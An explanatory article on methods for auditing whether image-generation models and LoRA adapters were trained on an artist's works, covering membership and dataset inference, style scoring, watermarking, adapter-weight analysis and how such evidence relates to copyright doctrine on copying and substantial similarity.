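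Most tests produce a score, and the auditor flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of use but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case of use scores higher than a randomly chosen case of non-use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Even a test with a high AUC may find few cases of use if the auditor can tolerate only a few false alarms, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

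Good error rates can still produce mostly wrong accusations. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 adapters on a site used an artist's works, and that she has a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test correctly flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags about 47 of the other 950. Fewer than half of the flags are right. In general, if b is the share of adapters that used her works,

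share of flags that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Detecting every adapter that used the artist's works would hardly help, because the test would then flag 50 adapters correctly and still flag about 47 wrongly. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would help much more, leaving 45 correct flags and 9 or 10 wrong ones. The artist can also test only adapters whose descriptions mention her. If half of those used her works, about 95% of the original test's flags will be right.

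She could also run a second test on the adapters that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the wrong ones would remain. But two tests that both respond to an artist's style will tend to be wrong about the same adapters.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether one particular picture was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the pictures in its training set, so an unusually low error on a picture suggests that the trainer used it. The auditor measures this error with the same loss that training minimises, but averages it over steps and noise for the candidate picture alone:

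R(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

If R(x) is below a threshold, she concludes that the picture was in the training data. She sets the threshold by measuring R on comparable pictures that the trainer did not use. She needs the weights, which anyone can download for most shared adapters, and a caption, which she may have to guess.

SecMI refines this idea by comparing errors as the model adds and removes noise, and PIA does so by comparing predictions for clean and noisy versions of a picture. Their published results looked promising, but Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found a serious flaw in how researchers had tested them. A common test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used training pictures from LAION, a huge web collection, and unused pictures from MS-COCO, a separate collection of photographs. Liang and You repeated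 that test and then ran another with unused pictures from LAION.

| Method | Unused pictures from MS-COCO: TPR at 1% FPR | AUC | Unused pictures from LAION: TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 28.9% | 0.70 | 1.3% | 0.52 |
| PIA | 31.2% | 0.76 | 1.3% | 0.54 |
| PFAMI | 21.2% | 0.59 | 1.6% | 0.51 |

Guessing would give 1% and 0.5, so the methods were almost useless once the two groups matched. They had apparently been detecting differences between the collections. To show how large those differences were, Liang and You trained a "blind" classifier on the pictures alone, without using Stable Diffusion. It identified 90% of the training pictures in the MS-COCO test, with a false positive rate of 12%.

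Liang and You also tested methods that train a second neural network on the model's internal responses to used and unused pictures. These methods made no errors on the pictures that had trained the second network. On new pictures from three better-matched tests, they wrongly flagged between 11% and 43% of the unused ones. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, still describe most membership tests as close to random on unbiased benchmarks for large models.

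These results are less discouraging for adapters. Base models are trained on each picture only once or twice, which barely changes their error on it. Liang and You criticise earlier tests for using models trained on each picture hundreds of times, and this criticism is fair for audits of base models. But people normally train adapters with that much repetition, as Wu, Zhang and Wu did in their extraction experiments. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian and Li, 2026) describes fine-tuned models as highly vulnerable to membership inference.

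The number of times a model is trained on each picture probably matters more to detection than whether the model was fine-tuned. In Liang and You's better-matched tests, SecMI, PIA and PFAMI performed at about the level of chance on a version of SDXL that its developers had fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic pictures, using each picture once. A test therefore won't necessarily work on a fine-tuned model, and one that failed on Stable Diffusion may still work on a 40-picture adapter.

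Some membership tests need only a model's outputs. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) proposes one as an auditing tool for artists. The test is based on how closely generated images resemble the candidate picture, and the paper tries it on models from Civitai, a large model-sharing site. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, use only a service's function for making variations of an uploaded picture. Even the last step of the noising process does not completely hide a picture, so Lian and Li put traces of the candidate's content into the starting noise and examine the image that the model generates from it. These methods matter most when a company runs an adapter as an online service without releasing the file.

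### Finding comparable pictures

An artist can easily repeat the MS-COCO mistake with her own work. Suppose she suspects that a trainer copied her online portfolio in 2024, and she uses pictures she made in 2026 for comparison. She may have changed her palette, software or file sizes by then. The model might have a lower error on the older pictures because they contain large areas of flat colour, which are easy to predict. The older pictures may also have been in the base model's training data before anyone made the adapter.

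Unpublished pictures from the same period, saved in the same format, would make a better comparison set. Even those may differ from the published works, because artists tend to publish their best work and hold back rough sketches. The auditor can check for such differences with the blind classifier, which never uses the suspect model. If it can distinguish the two groups, the auditor can't be sure that a difference in the model's error comes from training.

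If the model uses an adapter, the auditor can also measure R(x) with the adapter switched off and again with it on, and use the drop in error as her score. A picture that is easy to predict will have a low error both times, so the drop will be small. She still needs comparison pictures, because an adapter that has learned the artist's style may also reduce the error on works it wasn't trained on. *CGI-DM* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed for models fine-tuned on a few images of one style or object.

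### Dataset inference

Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many pictures. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) report in *CDI* that an owner with as few as 70 works can determine with more than 99% confidence whether a diffusion model was trained on them. The auditor collects one group of works suspected of being in the training data and another of works that were not used, then extracts several membership features from each picture. She fits a model that combines these features into a score, and uses a statistical test to compare the two groups' scores.

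A simple calculation shows why pooling helps. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that used pictures score half a standard deviation higher on average than comparable unused ones. With n pictures in each group, the expected difference between the group averages, measured in standard errors, is

z = 0.5 × √(n/2)

At a false positive rate of 5%, a test on one picture would detect its use only 13% of the time. Comparing 40 used pictures with 40 unused ones would detect the use of the artist's works 72% of the time, and comparing 70 of each would detect it 91% of the time.

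Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the comparison set. If the trainer used none of the artist's works, but her older pictures score half a standard deviation higher than her newer ones, the test with 70 pictures in each group will wrongly flag the adapter 91% of the time, and adding more pictures raises that rate. The 99% confidence figure has the same weakness, because it holds only if the trainer's use of the pictures is the sole difference between the groups. The probability that a flagged adapter was trained on the works also depends on how common such adapters are, so the 99% figure does not give that probability.

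The unused pictures are the hardest part to obtain, especially for an illustrator who publishes everything she finishes. Łapacz and colleagues therefore create substitutes by altering the suspect pictures with an image generator of a different type from the suspect model. Generated pictures carry slight traces of the generator, so the researchers also compress and reconstruct the originals with part of the same software to give both groups similar traces.

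Their method estimates what share of the works the trainer used, instead of giving a yes or no answer. It treats the suspect works' scores as a mixture:

p_U(s) = π · p_M(s) + (1 − π) · p_N(s)

Here p_U is the distribution of scores among the suspect works, p_M the distribution for used pictures, p_N the distribution for unused ones, and π the share of the suspect works that were used. The generated pictures provide p_N, and a standard statistical procedure estimates π.

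On four autoregressive models, which build images piece by piece, the average error in the estimated share was 6 to 13 percentage points with 1,000 suspect pictures. On the one diffusion model Łapacz and colleagues tested, which makes images by removing noise, the error was 22 to 28 points, depending on the procedure. Always answering "half" would give an average error of about 25 points if the true shares were evenly spread. Reconstructing the suspect pictures was meant to reduce the error, but it increased it on this model under all four procedures. Łapacz and colleagues call the method reliable, but their results do not support that for diffusion models.

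With genuine unused pictures as the comparison set, the error on the diffusion model fell to between 7 and 10 points, which is good evidence that the comparison set was the main problem. The error also depended on sample size. With 100 suspect pictures and generated substitutes, it ranged from 22 to 48 points on the same model, and many illustrators have fewer than 100 pictures.

An older way to get a fair comparison is to train "shadow" models that imitate the suspect model on known data. Łapacz and colleagues reject this for large generators because a single shadow model can take more than 1,500 hours to train on a powerful processor, while their own method took 42.5 minutes. Adapters take so little time and computing power to train that an auditor could make dozens of them, with and without the disputed pictures, but the auditor would still have to guess the trainer's captions and settings.

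### Style auditing

Style auditing compares a model's outputs with an artist's works as a whole. Du, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ArtistAuditor*, designed a version that does not need the weights, a list of the training pictures or any change to the works before publication. The auditor follows these steps:

1. She collects the artist's works, about 20 in the experiments, and adds cropped, flipped and recoloured copies. She also collects works by other artists.
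2. She runs each picture through VGG, an existing image-recognition network, and records features from four of its layers. The early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and the later ones to shapes and parts of objects.
3. She trains a classifier to give the artist's works a score of 1 and other artists' works a score of −1. Imitations are never exact, so she also trains it to give famous paintings and the suspect model's versions of them similar scores.
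4. She prompts the suspect model for about 20 images, including the artist's name in the prompts, and scores them.

The simplest rule is to flag the model if the average score is above zero. A stricter rule uses a t-test, with the statistic

t = c̄ / (s/√n)

where c̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of images. The auditor flags the model only if t is large enough to make an average of zero or less implausible.

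Du and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on works by half of the artists in a collection and used the other half to measure false positives. The AUC was at least 0.937 in all six combinations of model and collection. For 50 artists from WikiArt, however, the simple rule's false positive rate was between 7% and 26%. The t-test reduced it to between 0% and 18%. If an artist searched 1,000 adapters, 50 of which used her works, the simple rule would wrongly flag about 240 at the highest of these rates.

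The highest false-positive rates came from SDXL, and Du and colleagues suspect that its developers had already trained it on some of the WikiArt paintings. If so, some of these false positives came from real use of an artist's work by SDXL's developers, not by whoever fine-tuned it. An auditor can check for this by running the same prompts with the adapter switched off.

False positives were rarer in a second collection of 30 mostly less famous artists, and SDXL had none. But only 15 of the 30 artists could produce a false positive. A test that wrongly flagged 18% of artists would still flag none of 15 about one time in twenty, so the SDXL result is weak evidence that the false positive rate is very low.

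Du and colleagues also tested cases where the auditor has different works by the artist from those the trainer used. They emphasise that accuracy on Kandinsky, one of the base models, fell by only 2.6 percentage points. The other two base models did much worse. The table gives detection rates under the simple rule, calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rates.

| Base model | Auditor has the works used in training | Auditor has other works by the artist |
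|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 93% | 45% |
| SDXL | 89% | 45% |
| Kandinsky | 100% | 83% |

An artist who does not know what the trainer copied can still use the test, because it detects nearly half of the cases from her other works. This also means that the test responds to her style and cannot identify the pictures in the training set. Du and colleagues adapted the membership test from *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* for comparison, and it did worse in this situation, with accuracy between 51% and 71%.

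The false positive rates do not cover the most awkward case, which is a close imitator of the artist. If a painter has learned to paint in the artist's style and someone trains an adapter on his pictures with his consent, the outputs may look like the artist's work. A style audit may then flag the adapter although the trainer used none of her works. The experiments used other artists chosen at random, who were unlikely to be close imitators. An auditor could also train the classifier on known imitators, but it would then have far fewer differences by which to tell their work from hers.

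Du and colleagues included the artists' names in both the training captions and the test prompts. Replacing the names with invented trigger words would probably make the audit harder. When the auditor and trainer used different captioning software, accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 95% to 85%. Heavy JPEG compression of the outputs reduced the AUC on the same model from 0.992 to 0.921, although retraining the classifier recovered most of the loss.

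Other researchers have studied how well software can recognise an artist's style across many images. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) compares sets of images with works by 372 artists, on the reasoning that a style consists of elements that often occur together but may not all appear in one picture. It finds that simple prompts put about 20% of the artists at risk of having their styles copied. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) uses 1.95 million generated images to test whether software can tell which of 110 artists were named in the prompt. Trained classifiers did best on artists in their training data, while general measures of style adapted better to new artists with pronounced styles. Prompts that named several artists were the hardest, which suggests that adapters that mix several people's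 work may also be hard to audit.

### Reading the adapter file

An auditor can also examine an adapter without generating any images. Liu and colleagues treat the numbers in each adapter file as one long list. Principal component analysis compresses the list to about 150 numbers that capture most of the variation between adapters. The auditor then looks for the known adapters closest to the suspect one.

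Liu and colleagues' reference library contained 3,360 adapters, 24 for each of 140 artists. They tested it with new adapters trained on paintings that none of the library's adapters had used. The weight-based method matched new adapters to the right artist about as well as the best image-based methods did when those methods had access to the training pictures. When the image-based methods had to rely on generated images, as they usually would in practice, the weight-based method did considerably better in most tests.

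Every new adapter in the test came from an artist who was already in the library. If a suspect adapter imitates an artist outside the library, a search for the nearest match will still return the closest artist inside it. The experiment does not measure how often this would mislead an auditor. She would need to limit how distant a match can be and test that limit separately on artists outside the library.

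The adapters were also much more uniform than those people share online. In the main experiments, they all used Stable Diffusion 1.5, rank 16 and the same training settings. Civitai hosted more than 225,000 fine-tuned models in May 2025, 97% of them LoRA adapters. Those adapters had ranks from 2 to 384, and only 31% used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues got similar results in early experiments with other ranks and with SDXL, but they list different training settings, mixed authorship and different base models as unsolved problems.

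The method recognised artists from paintings not used in its library, so it has the same limitation as style auditing. An adapter trained on a skilled imitator's work could be close to the original artist's adapters. Both tests may therefore make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation for independent tests suggests.

Another method estimates how many pictures the trainer used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, noticed that adapters trained on fewer pictures tend to make larger changes to the base model, perhaps because they overfit faster. One measure of the change is the sum of the squared entries of each update matrix ΔW, which is BA in a LoRA adapter:

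s = Σ |ΔWᵢⱼ|²

Salama and colleagues got slightly better results from the singular values of ΔW, which measure its strength in each of its independent directions. For each layer, their program finds the most similar layer among adapters with known training sets and records how many pictures that adapter was trained on. The number recorded most often is the estimate.

The program picked the correct number of training pictures from six options (1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50) 86% of the time, which does not show that it could tell 37 pictures from 40. The pictures were ordinary photographs sorted by subject, not one artist's works. Accuracy fell to 77% on Stable Diffusion 2. It fell to 60% if the trainer added mirror images of the training pictures, which is common and easy to do.

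The count could help an auditor check a trainer's account, though it does not identify the pictures or their owner. If the trainer admits to using 10 of an illustrator's pictures but the file looks much more like an adapter trained on 40, the auditor has a reason to ask about the rest. The evidence would be weaker if the trainer had used unusual settings.

### Marking works before publication

An artist can also prepare for an audit by embedding a faint signal in her pictures before she publishes them. If somebody trains a model on them, it may learn to reproduce the signal, which software can then look for in the model's outputs. This cannot help with works already online without the signal.

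Marking avoids much of the comparison-set problem because the artist chooses the signal at random. Suppose the signal is a secret string of 30 binary digits. If a detector reads essentially random digits from unmarked outputs, the chance that at least 25 of them match the string is about 1 in 6,000. A human imitator would not normally reproduce the signal, so marking can distinguish an adapter trained on the artist's files from one trained on an imitator's paintings in her style. However, an adapter trained on the outputs of another marked model might also carry the signal.

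The signal survives fine-tuning much better with some methods than with others. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) re-tested four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives detection accuracy for LoRA adapters trained without changing the part of the model that processes text.

| Marking method | Faces | Pokémon | WikiArt |
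|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS | 40% | 94% | 82% |
| DiffusionShield | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| WatermarkDM | 97% | 98% | 71% |
| SIREN | 55% | 57% | 53% |

SIREN did little better than guessing. DiffusionShield was the only method that worked consistently, even when only some of the training pictures carried the mark, as may happen if a trainer finds older, unmarked copies of an artist's pictures. DIAGNOSIS became much less accurate with mixed training sets, and neither of the other two could reliably trace the mark. Accuracy also depended on the fine-tuning method. With DreamBooth on WikiArt, it was almost 100% for DiffusionShield but only 30% for DIAGNOSIS.

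The main results give no accuracy figures for models trained on unmarked pictures, so an artist can't read a false positive rate from the table. The calculation for 30 random digits holds only if the detector reads random digits from unmarked outputs, and she should test that on adapters she knows did not use her work. Wang and colleagues found that marking generally made fine-tuned models' outputs worse, which can also harm legitimate users.

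The DIAGNOSIS and DiffusionShield marks withstood blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, which are common when people copy pictures around the web. But Wang and colleagues also built a tool to remove marks, and report that it can erase them completely without harming the fine-tuning. Checking for marks may therefore detect use by a careless trainer but miss use by one who expects an audit, so finding no mark in an adapter's outputs does not prove that its maker did not use the artist's works.

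## Whether an audit can tell protected expression from reusable manner

An artist who proves that someone used her picture can still lose her case if the jury finds that the two works are not substantially similar. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026) reports that the tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis to make a tattoo. She admitted that the tattoo came from the photograph, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*. The jury still found no substantial similarity, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). No provenance check could have given Sedlik better evidence of copying in fact.

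### What each audit result is evidence of

The table matches audit results to the two things an artist has to prove about an output.

| Audit result | Copying in fact | Substantial similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive membership or dataset inference | Good evidence, if the comparison pictures are fair | No evidence |
| Artist's hidden mark in the outputs | Good evidence, if unmarked controls test negative | No evidence |
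| Style match, from outputs or weights | Weak evidence | Not enough on its own |
| Near copy of a particular picture | Strong evidence, unless the base model also produces it | Strong evidence, if the shared parts are original |
| No positive result | Weak evidence that the trainer did not use the works | Evidence only about the outputs examined |

An artist suing over training mostly has to prove copying in fact, and American courts may require little evidence of it at the start of a case. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Sarah Andersen did not have to identify which of her works were in the training data. The National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court* explains that the judge relied on the dataset's size, five billion images, and on a search website that apparently listed some of her works. An artist suing over an adapter trained on 40 pictures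 can't rely on size in the same way. For claims about outputs, American judges still require a plausible allegation of substantial similarity, as Whitford (2026) reports in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*.

A style match can be evidence of copying in fact even if copyright protects none of the style. But the Ninth Circuit said in *Skidmore* that the similarities must point to copying rather than "coincidence, independent creation, or prior common source". A style match rules out coincidence fairly well, but not independent creation or a common source.

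The trial judge in *Skidmore* also worried that jurors would confuse the two questions. Skidmore's lawyers wanted to play recordings of "Taurus" while asking Jimmy Page whether he had heard it. The judge allowed this only with the jury out of the room, because jurors might have used the recordings to compare the songs, and the recordings contained elements that Skidmore's copyright did not cover. An audit report that gives a single score for "similarity to the artist" carries the same risk, since much of the score may come from her palette.

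### Other explanations for a style match

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* lists several innocent reasons why two works may be alike. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) includes a common predecessor, accurate pictures of the same thing, coincidence, and copying by the claimant from the defendant. How much a style match proves depends on which of these explanations the auditor is comparing with use of the artist's works:

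odds of use after a match = odds before × P(match if used) / P(match if not used)

Suppose a test flags 45% of adapters trained on an artist's works and 5% of adapters trained on works by randomly chosen artists. A flag then multiplies the odds that the trainer used the artist's works by nine. If the trainer says he used a close imitator's pictures instead, and the test would flag 40% of adapters trained on those, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

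*Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) proves that a court needs less similarity to infer copying in fact when the evidence of access is stronger. It finds no clear justification for the inverse ratio rule's further step of lowering the threshold for substantial similarity.

Artists from the same school are a common source of false matches. Two illustrators may have had the same teacher or learned from the same Victorian picture books, now in the public domain. An auditor can test whether shared influences explain a match by training adapters on the old books and on work by the school's other members. If those adapters match the artist's style as well as the suspect adapter does, the match is very weak evidence that the suspect adapter was trained on her work.

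If the base model had already learned from the artist's works, the adapter may make that knowledge easier to draw out. Images made with the adapter switched off may then understate how much the base model had learned, and a trainer could get a convincing imitation by fine-tuning on only a few of her works, or perhaps none.

An imitator who licenses his pictures to a trainer may have both imitated the illustrator's manner and drawn her character Pim, the fox postman. A model trained on those pictures could then produce infringing outputs, even though a membership test on the illustrator's own pictures would correctly come out negative. The same is true of an adapter trained on fan drawings.

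Synthetic training pictures can have the same effect. A trainer might prompt a commercial model with the illustrator's name, save 200 results and train an adapter on them. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a paper on models trained on other models' output, notes that in earlier disputes over visual art the court had both works and could see how protected elements passed from one to the other. Here a court could still compare Pim with the output, but without records it might not be able to trace the steps between them.

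Unremarkable outputs don't show that the trainer did not use the works. The adapter may have trained on each picture only once, or the auditor may not know the trigger word. The artist could still have a good claim over the copies made for training, as Thomson Reuters did against Ross, but she would have no output to sue over.

### Style scores

Researchers often measure style with the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. CSD is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on 511,921 pictures with tags for artists, media and movements, moving two pictures' lists closer together if the pictures shared any tag. The similarity score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 is a perfect match.

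Somepalli and colleagues tested CSD on about 80,000 WikiArt pictures by 1,119 artists. For 64.6% of the test pictures, the closest match was by the same artist, compared with 0.09% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between artists in the same movement. For example, it confused Claude Monet with two other Impressionists, Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley. In a survey, 30 untrained people did worse than CSD at choosing which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given picture. The survey is a useful comparison with human judgement of who made a picture, but it did not test judgements of infringement.

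They also suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. They called these figures a hypothesis, based on inspecting images for 96 artists, so 0.8 is not an established threshold for an audit, even for style.

Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked whether a high score points to the right artist. For artist k, the check compares two medians:

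g_k = w_k − c_k

Here w_k is the median similarity among the artist's own works, and c_k is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. If g_k is negative, the artist's works are typically more similar to the other artist's works than to each other. The gap g_k was negative for 20 of 89 artists. For example, works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan had a median similarity of 0.289 to each other but 0.319 to works by Ivan Shishkin, who also painted forests. The gap was clearly negative for only three of the 20 artists after allowing for sampling error, so the overall rate is more reliable than any one pair.

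The same problem appeared when Frochte trained LoRA adapters on artists with negative gaps. The table shows how many generated images scored closer to the artist used for training than to a rival. The corrected score adjusts for artists whose works lie unusually close together.

| Artist used for training | Rival | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 2 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
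| Frederic Leighton | John William Godward | 0 of 57 | 2 of 57 |
| Isaac Levitan | Ivan Shishkin | 9 of 60 | 18 of 60 |

An auditor relying on the ordinary score would have attributed most of the Levitan adapter's images to Shishkin, but all images from the adapters trained on the three rivals scored closer to the right artist. Frochte describes these three pairs as a case series, so the rates may not apply to other adapters.

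A positive gap can mislead an auditor too. Every Francisco Goya work in the collection was an etching, and all 23 images generated with his name scored closest to him. Frochte then removed the name from the prompts, keeping only the technique and subject, and all 18 new images still scored closest to Goya. The score was detecting etching, a technique that anyone may use.

Low scores are also ambiguous. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski's style appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images but not in version 2.1's. Somepalli and colleagues learned after their study that his work had reportedly been missing from the newer model's training data, and suspected the same of five other artists. But Stable Diffusion 2 also came with a different text encoder, so an artist's name could have stopped producing the style even if the pictures were still in the training data. When Frochte prompted FLUX.1-dev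 with the names of Van Gogh and Monet, fewer than 3% of the images scored closest to the painter named in the prompt, although it seems very unlikely that the model's developers used none of their paintings.

### Recognising an artist from many pictures

*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* describes ArtSavant, a tool that avoids some of these errors by judging a set of pictures together. One of its two methods, DeepMatch, classifies each picture by artist and names an artist for the set only if at least half of the pictures are assigned to that artist. On real paintings, it identified the artist of a single picture 72.8% of the time but recognised 89.3% of the 372 artists from sets of their work.

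The other method is TagMatch, and its matches can be explained. It labels pictures with terms from a list of 260 and looks for combinations that recur in an artist's work but are rare elsewhere. Its top-ranked artist was correct 61.6% of the time. Three people checked the labels on each of 1,000 pictures. A majority rejected the label in 17% of cases, and all three gave the same answer in only 51%. People evidently disagree about how to describe a picture, apart from any question of what the law protects.

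TagMatch can also recognise an artist by features that copyright does not protect. It matched generated images to Loiseau because they combined landscape, simple colours and impressionism, and he was the only one of the collection's 372 painters with all three labels. That does not make the combination original, and anyone may paint an impressionist landscape in simple colours.

In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) test instead whether two sets of works differ as a whole. Their method, which often needs only 5 to 10 images per set, distinguished AI-generated art from human art, and they take this as evidence that generative models do not mainly regurgitate their training data. However, such a result would not rule out copying by an adapter. If 95 of its images were new harbours and five were near copies of one illustration, the set could still differ clearly from the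 artist's works. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their test addresses an empirical question and that choosing which works to compare is a matter for legal argument.

### Language models as judges

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, try to automate the legal comparison itself. They follow the steps of *Computer Associates v. Altai*:

1. A model that can read images describes each picture's composition, colours, themes and other elements.
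2. Another model removes generic concepts, common patterns and elements from the public domain.
3. Three models score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1, see each other's reasons and may revise their scores, for up to five rounds.
4. A final model combines their answers, and the program reports infringement if the score exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on 4,000 image pairs from the D-Rep dataset. People had scored each pair for similarity from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as infringement. They also used 60 images of famous cartoon characters and 60 of famous artworks, half of which they considered infringing. The table gives the accuracy of four methods. PDF-Emb is a copy detector that its developers trained on other D-Rep pairs.

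| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

CopyJudge did much better than the copy detectors on cartoon characters, which can look different from picture to picture and still be recognisable. This is promising for a character like Pim. On artworks, it got only two more images right than SSCD.

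The D-Rep result is less impressive than it looks. The reported scores imply that people had rated about 27% of the pairs at 4 or more, so a program that always answered "no infringement" would have been right about 73% of the time. They also imply that CopyJudge found a little under half of the highly similar pairs, and that about 45% of the pairs it flagged were false positives. SSCD's accuracy was low because Liu and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise a measure that rewards finding the positive pairs, which led SSCD to flag far too many.

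None of the labels came from a court. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) similarly bases its dataset on common sense and agreement among annotators rather than legal thresholds. CopyJudge's filtering step also works from the two pictures alone, so it could not detect that the illustrator had taken Pim from an old children's book. *Altai* was also a software case, and *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) notes that the boundary of expression can shift between media.

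*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) introduces PSALM, a judge for text based on EU law. It scores features such as narrative voice, character and plot, and accounts for exceptions such as parody and pastiche. When Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned Llama models on translated historical Dutch literature, similarity rose on every dimension relevant to infringement. But some models already showed noticeable similarity to the books before fine-tuning, so a score means little without a comparison model.

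PSALM's account of the law is also open to question. It lists overall impression among the factors that courts weigh, but six months earlier, in *Mio*, the EU's Court of Justice had rejected overall visual impression as the measure of infringement. Scharrenberg and Sun accept that legal experts still need to check how PSALM's scores relate to infringement.

### A two-stage audit

These results suggest keeping proof of use separate from the comparison of pictures. Suppose the illustrator suspects that a stranger's adapter was trained on her 40 pictures. In the first stage, her auditor trains control adapters without those pictures, using the same base model and settings as close as possible to those of the suspect adapter. Some controls are trained on pictures by known imitators, some on works by artists from the same school or artists who influenced it, and some on synthetic images made with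 her name. The auditor also trains a few adapters on the 40 pictures to check that the test can detect their use.

She then runs the same membership or dataset test on every adapter and calculates

p = (1 + controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + all controls)

If none of 99 control models scores as high as the suspect model, p is 0.01. This calculation assumes that the suspect would resemble the controls if its trainer had not used the artist's pictures. An audit should therefore report each kind of control separately. If only ten controls were trained on imitators' work and none scores as high as the suspect, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, for the hypothesis that the trainer used an imitator's work.

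The strongest sentence she can write at this point is something like:

> If the trainer had used none of these 40 pictures, a result this high would be very unlikely, because none of 99 comparable adapters made without them reached it.

This does not mean there is a 99% probability that he used the pictures. A test on the whole group also does not identify which ones he used, and the sentence does not concern the outputs.

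The second stage compares selected outputs with particular works:

1. The auditor fixes the prompts and the number of images in advance, and keeps every image so that nobody can accuse her of hiding the unremarkable ones.
2. She uses copy detectors and her own eyes to find the closest of the artist's works to each output.
3. She lists what the two pictures share and sets aside what is generic, using earlier works by other artists as evidence.
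4. She runs the same prompts through the control adapters and records which of the remaining details they also produce.

The trial court in the *Ross* litigation did a similar check by hand, comparing 2,830 of Ross's training questions with Westlaw's headnotes and with the judicial opinions behind both. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that the court found copying in fact and substantial similarity for 2,243 headnotes, whose wording closely matched the questions but not the opinions. The opinions served as a control, since similarities between a question and a headnote could have come from the opinion behind both. An illustrator's auditor has a harder task because she can't get a complete set of the pictures that might have influenced both the illustrator's work and the model's output.

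*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022) gives a theoretical version of this comparison. It measures the creative effort needed to produce the disputed work with and without access to the original's copyrightable elements. A large difference suggests that the original supplied much of the expression. Control adapters can provide a rough practical equivalent, but the formal definition still requires somebody to decide which elements are copyrightable.

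*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows how a comparison of outputs can fail for practical reasons. According to Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI*, Getty began the trial relying on only 13 example works, whose ownership was still in dispute. Stability had also blocked Stable Diffusion from generating those works, and witnesses gave little support to Getty's claim about the outputs, which Getty dropped during the trial. An artist's auditor should therefore save the outputs early and choose works that the artist clearly owns.

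For an output that shows Pim in a boat, the strongest sentence after this stage might be:

> This output and the illustration both show a torn ear, a patched blue coat and a brass whistle. That combination did not appear in any of the earlier illustrations checked or in any image from the controls.

If a model generates a harbour in the artist's palette and line, the auditor may have no shared details left to list after removing what anyone may use. The auditor should then report finding no shared details beyond palette and line, and leave the parties to argue about whether those are protected expression.

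### The judgement that remains

The obvious objection is that the second stage already depends on the legal question, because the auditor has to decide what is generic, and her answer depends on how she describes each element. "A fox in a coat" is common, but "a fox with a torn ear in a patched blue coat" may be unique. She cannot learn which description a court would use by measuring how often each appears. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* assumes that somebody will supply definitions of ideas and substantial similarity from outside its mathematics, and says that precise ones may be impossible.

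A fixed similarity threshold would not separate protected expression from reusable manner. *AMCR* (2025), a system for assessing copyright risk, treats an image as infringing when its similarity to a protected picture exceeds a set number. But Hacohen and colleagues point out that courts require closer similarity when the protected work is less original. The threshold would therefore have to vary by picture, and setting it would require judging how original each one is.

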